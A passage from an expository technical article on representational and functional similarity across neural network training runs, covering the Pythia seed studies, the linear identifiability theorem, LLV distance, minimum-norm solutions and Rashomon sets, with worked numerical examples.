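2. From step 16 to 256, the models become much more alike. They learn how common each token is, but mostly ignore the context.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, they start to use the context and quickly diverge.
4. After step 2,000, the larger models slowly become more alike again. The smallest hardly do, and finish with about as much divergence as they had at the start.

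During the third phase, every model's predictions keep improving even as they become less similar to the other models' predictions. Trott saw 1-back heads form in Pythia models during this phase, at about step 1,000, so the runs were developing a similar component while their outputs diverged.

The models ended up agreeing more on frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and pronouns, than on rare tokens and content words, such as nouns and adjectives. They also agreed strongly on tokens that were very easy for them to predict. On rare tokens, they diverged more after training than before it. They may still have learned something about these tokens, since untrained models agree only because they all give nearly equal probabilities to every token.

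Fehlauer and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern when the models had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The third and fourth phases also appeared in BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words. The researchers could not test BERT for the first two phases because no early checkpoints were available.

The seeds came from a collection that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, built by training nine new runs at each of the five sizes, giving ten per size with the originals. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions and found that, with two exceptions, models of the same size had similar accuracy. They then compared the individual answers using Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

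κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, agreement between models trained from different seeds peaked at a κ of about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If each model chose each of four options equally often, a κ of 0.5 would mean that two models gave different answers to 37.5% of the questions. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that agreement was high early on because the models were choosing the same wrong answers, rather than because they shared knowledge.

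They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations. The probes' results were similar across seeds, so the runs seem to encode similar amounts of this information despite giving different answers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show whether two models encode it in the same way or use it.

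The two exceptions were 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, which had sudden rises in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3 in their comparison, so their largest models were not all equally good, and the results for them may overstate the divergence between typical runs. This makes their finding that larger models reconverge faster more credible. How far the trend continues is uncertain, because even the largest models in both studies were small.

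### Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs

Networks that agree on ordinary test data can still differ on other inputs. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues gave their 50 image classifiers stress tests, which are designed to probe behaviour that an ordinary test misses. The classifiers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points on ordinary photographs but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions, where accuracy averaged 19.7%. The researchers found little relationship between a classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs and on corrupted ones, so picking the classifier with the best ordinary test score would not reliably give the most robust one.

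The average pair of classifiers disagreed on 51% of the photographs in ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects in unusual settings and positions, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of this increase is unsurprising, because the classifiers were right on only 26% of the ObjectNet photographs, and less accurate models can disagree on more photographs. A second group of networks, which had first trained on a much larger photo collection, disagreed less, but their disagreement also rose, from 9% on ordinary photographs of those objects to 25% on ObjectNet.

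Unfamiliar inputs don't need to look strange. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random initialization in the last stage of training. The networks' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of the networks had almost the same match between predicted probabilities and actual rates of disease on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different matches on the new one.

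*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports a similar effect in a more recent kind of model, a language model adapted to transcribe speech. It compares six training seeds of the model. On clean recordings from the same collection as the training data, the highest and lowest word error rates were 0.04 percentage points apart, compared with 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The study attributes most of the increase to the change in the type of data and part of it to harder recordings.

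With a larger model and three seeds, the gap between the best and worst runs was 0.06 points on familiar recordings and 2.66 on Common Voice. The Common Voice gap was smaller than it was across six runs of the smaller model, but three runs usually span a narrower range than six, so we can't conclude from this that larger models are more consistent.

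## Does agreement in outputs force agreement in representations?

Two networks can have the same outputs on every input and still have different representations, like the XOR networks with hidden units (a, b, AND) and (OR, AND). But those networks have only one output. A language model assigns a probability to each of tens of thousands of tokens, so exact agreement between two language models is a much stronger condition. If networks have enough outputs, exact agreement forces their last hidden layers to be linearly equivalent, but approximate agreement does not.

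### The linear identifiability theorem

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for a family of models that includes many classifiers and language models, such as BERT and GPT-2. A model in this family turns each input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers, called the embedding. This is the representation at the last hidden layer. The model also has a readout vector g(y), again of M numbers, for each possible label y. In a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the label's score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities:

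p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y)) over all labels, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a second network, with embedding f′ and readout vectors g′, gives every label the same probability as the first network does, for every input. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Choose a reference label y₀. In the first network, the logarithm of p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), because Z(x) cancels.
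2. The second network has the same probabilities, so f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).
3. This is a single equation, but f(x) has M entries. So take M other labels and make the differences g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of an M × M matrix L. Do the same for the second network to get L′. The M equations together are Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. If L is invertible, then f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

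The matrix A depends only on the readout vectors, so the same linear map works for every input. The readouts differ in a way that compensates for A and leaves all the differences between scores unchanged.

The proof needs a diversity condition, which has two parts in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025). First, there must be M labels whose readout differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. This makes L invertible. Second, there must be M inputs whose embedding differences f(x) − f(x₀) from a reference input are also linearly independent. This makes A invertible, because a map that lost a dimension could not produce embeddings that vary in all M dimensions.

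### A two-dimensional example

Suppose two networks classify photographs as cats, dogs or cars, and each has a two-dimensional embedding. Their readout vectors are:

| Label | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Car | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The first network gives one photograph the embedding (2, 1). The scores are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for car, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To get the same probabilities, the second network must have f′₁ = 2 and f′₁ + f′₂ = 1, so its embedding is (2, −1). The same reasoning applies to every photograph, so the first network's embedding is always (f′₁, f′₁ + f′₂), and A has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

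The geometry can still differ. If the first network gives another photograph the embedding (1, 2), the second must give it (1, 1). The two photographs are 1.4 apart in the first network and 2.2 apart in the second. The networks' CKA could therefore be below 1 even though their outputs are identical.

Without the car label, the theorem would not apply. The first network's probabilities would depend only on f₁ − f₂, leaving f₁ + f₂ free. One network could use this free direction to encode the brightness of the background, and another could use it for the animal's size. In general, the theorem requires at least M + 1 labels when the last hidden layer has M dimensions, so a classifier with ten classes can have at most nine. The theorem does not apply to the XOR networks for a similar reason, since a single output provides only one equation. Language models meet the requirement easily because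 they have many tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000, far more than its embedding has dimensions.

The condition on embeddings also matters. Suppose f₂ were zero for every photograph, so that the first network always gave dog and car the same score. A second network could match the first network's outputs with readout vectors (1, 0) for cat and (0, 0) for both dog and car. Its second embedding coordinate could then be anything.

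### What the theorem leaves undetermined

Linear equivalence doesn't determine which directions are features. Suppose the first network encodes a property of the input along a direction w, so that w·f(x) measures how strongly the property is present. The same quantity equals (Aᵀw)·f′(x) in the second network, so every direction in one embedding has a counterpart in the other. As with networks A and B from the addition example, the two classifiers share all their features if any direction counts as a feature, but not if only single units count.

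The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe the extension to earlier layers as an open problem. Two networks could compute linearly equivalent embeddings in different ways, so the theorem doesn't establish that they follow the same algorithm.

Its other main limitation is that it requires exactly equal outputs, which real networks never have. Roeder and colleagues therefore tested whether trained networks come close to linear equivalence. They used canonical correlation, which finds the linear combinations of two representations that correlate best and averages their correlations. This average is 1 if the representations are linearly equivalent.

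In a simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional embeddings, the correlation between two networks reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. The labels came from a network of the same design, so both networks could in principle learn the task exactly.

They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs to pick the bottom half of an image that belonged with a given top half. The networks' embeddings became more similar as training progressed, and ended up more similar when the networks had more training data or more hidden units (from 64 to 8,192).

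Finally, they compared GPT-2 models of four sizes on about 2,000 sentences. Across models, the last hidden layers were more closely related than any of the three earlier layers they tested. This fits the theorem but doesn't test it directly, because the models had different embedding sizes and unequal outputs.

### Why nearly equal outputs are not enough

Even if equal outputs guarantee linear equivalence, outputs that are nearly equal in KL divergence do not guarantee something close to it. Nielsen and colleagues proved this by constructing pairs of networks whose divergence shrinks towards zero while their embeddings stay fixed and are not linearly equivalent.

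A version of their construction works in two dimensions with four labels. Both networks give each label a readout vector of length ρ, but the second network swaps the vectors for car and ship. It also moves the embeddings of cars and ships to match. For simplicity, suppose every photograph of a given kind has the same embedding:

| Label | First readout vector | Second readout vector | First embedding | Second embedding |
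|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (ρ, 0) | (ρ, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, ρ) | (0, ρ) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Car | (−ρ, 0) | (0, −ρ) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Ship | (0, −ρ) | (−ρ, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

No linear map turns the first set of embeddings into the second. Such a map would have to leave (1, 0) and (0, 1) where they are, and a linear map that does that leaves every point where it is, but the cars and ships have different embeddings in the two sets. If the four kinds of photograph are equally common, the best linear map explains only half of the variance.

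For a photograph of a dog, both networks give dog a score of ρ and cat a score of 0. The first network gives car 0 and ship −ρ, while the second gives car −ρ and ship 0. Both therefore give dog the same probability and differ only in whether car or ship is less likely. As ρ grows, car and ship become so unlikely that this difference hardly affects the KL divergence, which falls from about 0.13 at ρ = 3 to 0.015 at ρ = 6 and 0.001 at ρ = 9.

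The KL divergence multiplies each difference in log probability by the probability. At ρ = 9, the two networks' log probabilities for car differ by 9, but the first network gives car a probability of only about 0.0001. The proof of the theorem uses unweighted log probabilities, so very unlikely labels carry as much information about the embedding as likely ones.

With more labels in a different order, the embeddings can be almost completely mismatched. When Nielsen and colleagues increased ρ from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings never exceeded 0.001.

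If each training input has a single correct label, both networks in such a pair can have a loss as close to zero as one likes. So for any tolerance above zero, the Rashomon set contains networks whose embeddings are far from linearly equivalent, provided the model class allows arbitrarily large networks and readout vectors. But the proof doesn't show that training would produce such a pair.

### Reordered classes in trained networks

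To see whether something similar happens in practice, Nielsen and colleagues trained ten classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, restricting the embedding to two dimensions so that they could plot it. Photographs of each class formed a cluster. Some clusters, such as cats and dogs or automobiles and trucks, were neighbours in every network, but the positions of others varied. Aeroplanes were next to birds in five networks, while in four others the frogs were between them.

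One pair of networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. Trucks were between automobiles and ships in the first network, and between automobiles and horses in the second. The researchers suggest that some classes are so alike that separating them would hurt performance, while others can go in several equally good places.

This is evidence that equally good trained networks can have dissimilar embeddings. It doesn't show that trained networks with nearly identical outputs can, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.13, which is not small. The embedding is also unusual in having only two dimensions, which forces ten classes into a plane where each has few neighbours. With more dimensions, a network might not be limited to one of these arrangements.

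### Measures of closeness that do work

Nielsen and colleagues also found a distance between outputs that does limit how different the embeddings can be. They call it the log-likelihood variance (LLV) distance. For each label y, let ψ(y) be the standard deviation across inputs of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) in the first network, and let ψ′(y) be the same quantity in the second. One then computes

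log p(y | x) / ψ(y) − log p′(y | x) / ψ′(y)

for every input and takes the standard deviation of the results. If this is zero, the two networks' scaled log probabilities differ only by a constant. The full distance repeats the calculation for the reference label, and again with inputs and labels in each other's roles, and takes the largest value. It also includes two terms with very small weights that make it a proper mathematical distance.

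Improbable labels still affect the LLV distance. Increasing ρ makes the log probabilities vary more, but it increases ψ by about the same factor. The LLV distance therefore stayed at about 1.32 in the simulation where the KL divergence fell to 0.0001.

If the LLV distance is at most ε, then under some further conditions the dissimilarity between the embeddings is at most 2Mε, where M is the embedding dimension. The dissimilarity is zero for networks that satisfy the linear identifiability theorem and can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 for a two-dimensional embedding and about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 model. The two CIFAR-10 classifiers had an LLV distance of about 1.55, so the bound is uninformative for them. The researchers acknowledge that the bound is loose and expect that a tighter one exists.

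*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) studies the same family of models using the distance between their scores, or logits. It proves that the representations are equivalent in the theorem's sense exactly when this distance is zero, and that they are close to equivalent when it is small. It also derives a bound from the KL divergence for models whose probabilities have a fixed lower limit. This bound doesn't contradict the example with the swapped labels, because the smallest probabilities there approach zero as ρ grows.

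Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points on a plane by their angle, using 20 seeds at each of five widths from 16 to 256 units. They kept only the networks with more than 90% accuracy. As width increased, the LLV distances between networks became smaller on average and varied less, and the networks' embeddings became more similar. This matches what Roeder and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, but neither experiment explains why width has this effect. Training may select more consistently among the possible solutions when networks are wider. Fewer available solutions are probably not the reason, since wider networks can represent more functions.

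### Exact solutions with almost any geometry

The theorem requires more labels than embedding dimensions. When a hidden layer has more dimensions than the outputs can determine, its representations can still vary greatly between networks whose outputs agree exactly. Braun and colleagues worked out how much they can vary in two-layer linear networks, where the output is W₂W₁x and the loss is the mean squared error. They derived every solution with the lowest possible training loss, without assuming any particular training method.

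They divide the directions in which inputs can vary into three kinds. Relevant directions affect the correct output. Irrelevant directions vary in the training data but have no effect on the solution's output. Unobserved directions don't vary in the training data at all. If X is a table with one training input per column, the hidden representation of any exact solution is

H = Q√S VᵀX + Γ₁PᵢX

The first term encodes the relevant directions. V and S come from the training data and describe these directions and their strengths, while Q can be any matrix with linearly independent columns. In the second term, Pᵢ extracts the irrelevant part of the input, and Γ₁ adds it to the hidden layer. Γ₁ can be almost any matrix, as long as the readout can cancel the irrelevant part wherever it mixes with the relevant part.

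Suppose the task is to output x₁ and ignore x₂. One network could have the hidden units (x₁, 0) with the readout (1, 0). Another could have (x₁ + x₂, x₂) with the readout (1, −1), which cancels x₂. Both networks solve the task exactly, but no linear map can recover the second representation from the first, because the first contains no information about x₂.

If Γ₁ is zero, all the solutions are linearly equivalent on the training inputs, as in the identifiability theorem. Their geometry can still vary, because Q can stretch and shear the representation. With irrelevant information, even linear equivalence is not guaranteed.

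To show how far this freedom goes, Braun and colleagues used a task that links items to their positions in a hierarchy. They found a solution whose hidden layer arranged the items in the shape of an elephant. The distances between items in that layer did not reflect the hierarchy, even though the network's outputs were perfect.

### Why small weights fix the geometry

The solutions with the smallest weights are much more alike than the full set of solutions. The simplest case is a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output that multiplies its input by 4. Any weights with w₂w₁ = 4 solve this task. For w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 4, the squared weights sum to 1² + 4² = 17, while for w₁ = w₂ = 2 they sum to 8, the smallest possible total. The only other solution with that total is w₁ = w₂ = −2, which reverses the sign of the hidden unit.

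In larger linear networks, the equivalent of this change of sign is a rotation or reflection of the whole hidden layer. Braun and colleagues proved that the training data fix everything else about the smallest solutions, including how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer. They call a representation task-specific if the training data determine these similarities, and task-agnostic if they depend on the choice of weights. The four kinds of exact solution compare as follows:

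| Kind of solution | What it minimizes, besides training error | Hidden geometry on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Combined squared size of the hidden activations W₁X and the readout W₂ | Fixed up to rotation or reflection |
| Minimum weight norm | Combined squared size of W₁ and W₂ | Fixed up to rotation or reflection |

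The last two kinds don't generally have the same geometry as each other. They coincide if the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction.

In the hierarchy task, items close together in the hierarchy did have similar representations in the solutions with minimum representation norm.

### Why robustness to noise can matter

A network might have small weights because they make it more robust, but whether they do depends on the type of noise. In the multiplication example, suppose we add random noise with variance σ² to the input. The network multiplies this noise by w₂w₁, which is 4 for every exact solution, so the noise always adds 16σ² to the expected squared error. Robustness to input noise therefore gives no reason to prefer one pair of weights to another.

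Now suppose that independent noise with variance σ² affects each weight. For an input of 1, the expected squared error is (w₁² + w₂²)σ² plus a term that is the same for all solutions. The first part is 17σ² for the weights 1 and 4, but only 8σ² for 2 and 2. The readout weight multiplies noise in the hidden unit's incoming weight, and the hidden activation multiplies noise in the readout weight, so balanced weights keep both effects small.

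Braun and colleagues proved the general version. Expected loss under input noise depends on the weights only through W₂W₁, so the least-squares solutions minimize it, including those with task-agnostic representations. But when they scaled the parameter noise suitably for each layer, only the solutions with minimum representation norm minimized the expected loss. Good performance on new data did not favour task-specific representations either, since even solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset could have task-agnostic ones.

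They found similar behaviour in nonlinear networks that recognize handwritten digits. These networks had 1,024 hidden units that replace negative values with zero, and were trained from small initial weights. The researchers could change one network's weights so that its hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. In another test, they added useless units, duplicated existing ones or rescaled the weights, while keeping the network's function exactly the same. When they added noise to the parameters, test error rose faster in the altered networks than in the originals.

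### How training could reach a small part of the Rashomon set

All the exact solutions have the lowest possible loss, so they belong to the Rashomon set at any tolerance. But the starting weights limit which of them training can reach. In the multiplication example, each step of gradient descent moves w₁ by an amount proportional to w₂, and w₂ by an amount proportional to w₁. If the steps are very small, this keeps w₁² − w₂² constant throughout training.

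A run that starts at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.2 must therefore end with w₂w₁ = 4 and w₁² − w₂² = −0.03, so both weights end very close to 2. Any other small positive starting weights lead to almost the same solution. The Rashomon set contains a whole curve of solutions, but training from small weights reaches only a tiny part of it. A run that starts at 0.5 and 5 instead ends near 0.79 and 5.04, far from the smallest solution. The starting weights thus determine whether separate runs converge on the same representation.

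Braun and colleagues note that their results are compatible with earlier evidence that gradient descent is implicitly biased towards certain solutions, and suggest that methods designed to favour small weights could have a similar effect. However, they did not prove that training reaches the smallest solutions.

A preference for small weights may also be less decisive in nonlinear networks. In the example with the swapped labels, both networks have the same loss, and their embeddings and readout vectors have the same lengths, so a preference for short vectors would not favor either arrangement. The reordered clusters in the CIFAR-10 classifiers suggest that trained networks can end up with different arrangements.

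Linear predictivity isn't a reliable test of whether two networks compute the same function. Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's, and the scores depended mainly on the kinds of solution involved rather than on whether the functions matched. Task-agnostic representations predicted others well even when the functions differed, because they retained information about the irrelevant inputs. Task-specific representations predicted task-agnostic ones poorly even when the functions were the same.

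### What one representation allows another network to do

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) find that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. This seems at first to conflict with the work of Braun and colleagues, who show that networks with the same representation can compute different functions.

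The explanation lies in what "functional similarity" means. Almudévar and Ortega define it through usable information, the information that a limited class of predictors can extract from a representation. If V is that class, such as all linear classifiers, the usable information that a representation Z contains about a label Y is

I(Z → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

where H(Y | Z) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve using Z, and H(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without any input. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the labels once the other is available. They are representationally similar if each can reconstruct the other using the allowed class of maps.

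If a map converts a second representation into a first, a predictor that works on the first also works on the second once the map is applied, provided the class of predictors allows such combinations. The reverse doesn't hold, because two representations can contain the same information about the labels but differ in what else they encode. For example, two layers could both encode which animal is in a photograph while only one also encodes the background colour.

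Almudévar and Ortega tested this on 58 image classifiers by comparing 12,459 pairs of layers. They used stitching to measure functional similarity, dividing the accuracy of the combined network by that of the original. Stitching can work well in one direction and badly in the other, so they used the lower of the two scores. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that functional similarity exceeded 0.95 also approached 1. But many pairs had high functional similarity despite low representational similarity. The study compared only networks of the same general type and did not include transformers, so it is unknown how well the pattern holds for language models.

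Braun and colleagues compare the outputs each network produces with its own readout. Almudévar and Ortega instead fix the task and the class of allowed maps, and ask what a suitable predictor could extract from each representation. Networks A and C from the addition example have identical hidden units but different readouts, so they compute different functions in Braun and colleagues' sense. They are still functionally similar for every task in Almudévar and Ortega's sense, because a predictor could extract the same information from either network's hidden units.

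The identifiability theorem is compatible with the claim that representational similarity isn't necessary for functional similarity. The theorem assumes that networks assign the same probabilities to more labels than the embedding has dimensions, while functional similarity can concern a single coarse distinction. Almudévar and Ortega tested coarser labels on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs with 100 classes grouped into 20 broader ones. With rare exceptions, which they attribute to noise in training the stitching layers, each pair of layers was at least as similar on the 20 broad classes as on the 100 narrow ones.

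## Can networks with identical features still disagree?

Networks A and C from the addition example have identical hidden units but compute different functions, so they can't both be good at the same task. But when features are strongly correlated, networks with identical features can have clearly different readouts and almost the same loss. A model with only two features can show this.

### Two shared features

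Suppose several networks rate how much each photograph looks like a dog. Their last hidden layers contain the same two features, x₁, which measures fur, and x₂, which measures a dog-like body shape. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.95, because photographs that show one usually show the other. The networks differ only in their readout w = (w₁, w₂), which gives the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The correct rating y is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ plus random noise with variance 1.

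The loss L(w) is the average of (y − w·x)². Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features, with rows (1, 0.95) and (0.95, 1), and let c contain each feature's covariance with y. Expanding the square gives

L(w) = E[y²] − 2wᵀc + wᵀΣw

where E is the average over all photographs. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when Σw = c. Here c = (0.975, 0.975), so the best readout is w* = (0.5, 0.5). Its loss is 1, the variance of the noise. Replacing c with Σw* and subtracting L(w*) leaves

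L(w) − L(w*) = (w − w*)ᵀΣ(w − w*)

If a readout's two weights differ from the best ones by a and b, this excess loss is a² + b² + 1.9ab. Raising both weights by 0.1 adds 0.039 to the loss. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 adds only 0.001, because the two features can largely substitute for each other.

### An elliptical Rashomon set

With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, or 1% of the lowest loss, the Rashomon set contains every readout whose excess loss is at most 0.01. These readouts fill an ellipse centred on w*. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of Σ, and the eigenvalue λ for each axis measures how steeply the loss rises in that direction. Each half-axis has length √(ε/λ):

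| Direction | Eigenvalue | Half-axis |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1): both weights change together | 1.95 | 0.072 |
| (1, −1): one weight rises as the other falls | 0.05 | 0.447 |

The second direction is the flat one. Moving 0.447 along it changes each weight by 0.447/√2 = 0.316, so the ends of the ellipse are (0.816, 0.184) and (0.184, 0.816). The first end, the fur readout, depends mostly on fur, and the second, the shape readout, depends mostly on shape. Each has an excess loss of 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.19 = 0.01, so both are in the set.

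In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) derive the volume of the Rashomon set for linear regression and note that it does not depend on the targets. For a given ε, the features determine the size and shape of the ellipse, and the target determines only its centre. Parikh uses a correlation of about 0.99 as an example. At exactly 0.99, the long half-axis would be 1, and the readout at one end of the ellipse, (1.207, −0.207), would count a dog-like shape as slight evidence against a dog.

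The target's noise does affect the set's size if the tolerance is a percentage of the lowest loss, as in *Variable Importance Clouds*. If the noise variance were 4, a tolerance of 1% would be 0.04, and both axes would double. Without noise, the set would shrink to w* alone. This fits Rudin's view that noisy problems have a stronger Rashomon effect.

### How much each readout relies on a feature

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici study linear models in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They express reliance on a variable as a ratio, the loss after scrambling it divided by the original loss, so a value of 1 means no reliance. For a linear model with squared loss, they show that the reliance on x₁ is

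1 + 2w₁(Cov(y, x₁) − w₂Cov(x₁, x₂)) / L(w)

They apply this to input variables, but the formula works equally well for features in a hidden layer:

| Readout | Loss | Reliance on fur | Reliance on shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Fur (0.816, 0.184) | 1.01 | 2.29 | 1.07 |
| Shape (0.184, 0.816) | 1.01 | 1.07 | 2.29 |

Scrambling the fur feature more than doubles the loss of the fur readout but raises the loss of the shape readout by only 7%. Both networks contain the feature, but only one uses it heavily.

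Fisher and his co-authors call the range of reliance across the whole Rashomon set "model class reliance". In this example, it runs from 1.07 to 2.29 for each feature. For linear models, they reduce finding the ends of this range to a series of quadratic problems that a computer can solve. They leave the equivalent calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

### Where the outputs differ

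The fur readout's output is (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.316(x₁ − x₂), and the shape readout's is (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 0.316(x₁ − x₂). The outputs match only when the features are equal. For a photograph of a fur coat, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, they are 0.63 and −0.63. In the training data, x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.316, so a difference of 2 is more than six standard deviations from the mean. Such photographs are so rare that the difference in outputs adds almost nothing to the loss.

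Suppose that a positive output means "dog" and that the features follow a normal distribution. Two outputs with a correlation of r can be drawn as directions separated by an angle of arccos(r). Their signs differ for photographs in two wedges of that angle, which make up arccos(r)/π of the circle. The fur and shape outputs each have a variance of 0.985 and their covariance is 0.965, so r = 0.980 and they disagree on about 6.4% of photographs. Each output has the opposite sign to the correct rating on about 25.4% of photographs, so the two networks show predictive multiplicity even though they have identical features and are equally accurate.

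One can also find every photograph on which some readout in the set disagrees with the best one. For a photograph with features x, the outputs across the whole set range over

w*·x ± √(ε xᵀΣ⁻¹x)

The photograph's classification depends on the choice of readout if this range includes zero. With w* as the baseline, the ambiguity is 6.5% and the discrepancy 3.2%. *ElliCE* (2026) uses a bound of this kind to look for the smallest change to a person's data that would lead to a favourable decision from every model in an approximate Rashomon set.

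### What happens when the correlation breaks

Now suppose the networks rate a new collection with so many hairless dogs and fur coats that fur and shape are uncorrelated. The features and readouts are unchanged, but the correlation between the two outputs falls to 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, and the networks now disagree on about 36% of photographs.

If the rule for the correct rating stays the same, both readouts now have the same excess loss, a² + b² = 0.2, because their errors are mirror images. Their loss rises from 1.01 to 1.20, while the best readout's loss stays at 1. If the rule also changes, so that the correct rating is x₂ plus noise, the fur readout's loss is 2.33 and the shape readout's is 1.07. Networks with the same features and equal training losses can therefore perform very differently on a stress test, as D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers did on pixelated photographs. The example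 doesn't show that readouts caused the variation in those classifiers.

The correlation in the training data matters mainly for unfamiliar inputs. On familiar inputs, the mean squared difference between the outputs of the best readout and any other in the set can't exceed ε, whatever the correlation. If the features had been uncorrelated during training, the Rashomon set would have been a circle of radius 0.1 around w*, and a later change in the correlation would have done much less damage.

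### Would training spread the readouts?

So far, the example shows that different readouts exist, but not that training would find them. With fixed features, the loss is strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches w* from any starting weights if it runs for long enough, so the seed alone would make no lasting difference. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) similarly notes that if the model class contains the best model, only that model remains in the Rashomon set with unlimited data and a tolerance of zero.

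However, separate runs rarely solve exactly the same problem, and the flat direction amplifies small differences between the problems. Because w* = Σ⁻¹c, shifting the feature-target covariance c along an eigenvector of Σ moves the best readout by the size of the shift divided by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. A shift of 0.01 along the flat direction moves it by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.64, 0.36). The same shift along the other axis moves it by 0.01/1.95 = 0.005. The larger move adds only 0.002 to the loss on the original problem, so the readout stays well within the Rashomon set.

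**Data resampling.** If each network learns its readout from its own sample of 500 photographs, the noise in the ratings will by chance be slightly correlated with the features. Along the flat direction, this chance covariance has a standard deviation of √(0.05/500) = 0.01, so the readout typically moves by 0.2. Along the other axis, the features vary more, so the chance covariance is larger, at 0.062, but it moves the readout by only 0.032. With 50,000 photographs, both movements would be ten times smaller.

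Parikh cites research in which the choice of data split often caused more variation than the random seed. But networks trained on the same photographs share the same chance covariance, so resampling can't explain why they differ.

**Early stopping.** Parikh notes that models from different points in a training run may all belong to the Rashomon set. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 0.61 along the steep axis and by 0.99 along the flat one. After 100 steps, the steep error is negligible, but 37% of the flat error remains. A run that started at (1, 0) is then at (0.68, 0.32), and one that started at (0, 1) is at (0.32, 0.68). Both have an excess loss of about 0.003. The seed does matter here because it sets the starting weights, but the difference between the runs almost vanishes after 1,000 steps. It would be small from the beginning if both runs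 started with weights near zero.

**Slight differences in features.** Suppose one network's fur feature contains independent noise with a variance of 0.05. The noisy feature still has a correlation of 0.976 with the original, so researchers would probably count the two as a match. But this network's best readout is (0.33, 0.66), with a loss of 1.008. If another network has the same amount of noise in its shape feature instead, its best readout is (0.66, 0.33). These two networks disagree on 4.8% of the training photographs, and on 21% if fur and shape become uncorrelated.

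This is probably the most realistic way for seeds to have a lasting effect, because the loss of a whole network is not convex and different runs can end with slightly different features. But it weakens the original claim, since the features are now closely matched rather than identical.

A penalty on large weights reduces the amplification. *Variable Importance Clouds* gives the formula for ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss and therefore the same constant to every eigenvalue. A constant of 0.05 doubles the flat eigenvalue to 0.10, so a shift of 0.01 moves the readout by 0.1 instead of 0.2.

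The uniqueness objection fails completely if the features are exactly redundant. If x₁ and x₂ were equal in every training photograph, the flat eigenvalue would be zero and every readout with w₁ + w₂ = 1 would be equally good. Gradient descent would always change both weights by the same amount, so the initial difference between them would never change. Changing only the seed could then produce very different readouts, which would agree on every training photograph but could disagree about a fur coat. But in the XOR networks with hidden units (a, b, AND, OR), the redundancy holds for every possible input, so their readouts can never disagree.

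### From two features to a whole layer

In a layer with many features, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid with one axis per weight. *ElliCE* holds the last hidden layer of a neural network fixed and varies only the final weights. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) does the same for image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with learned examples. In both cases, the problem reduces to finding the Rashomon set of a logistic regression.

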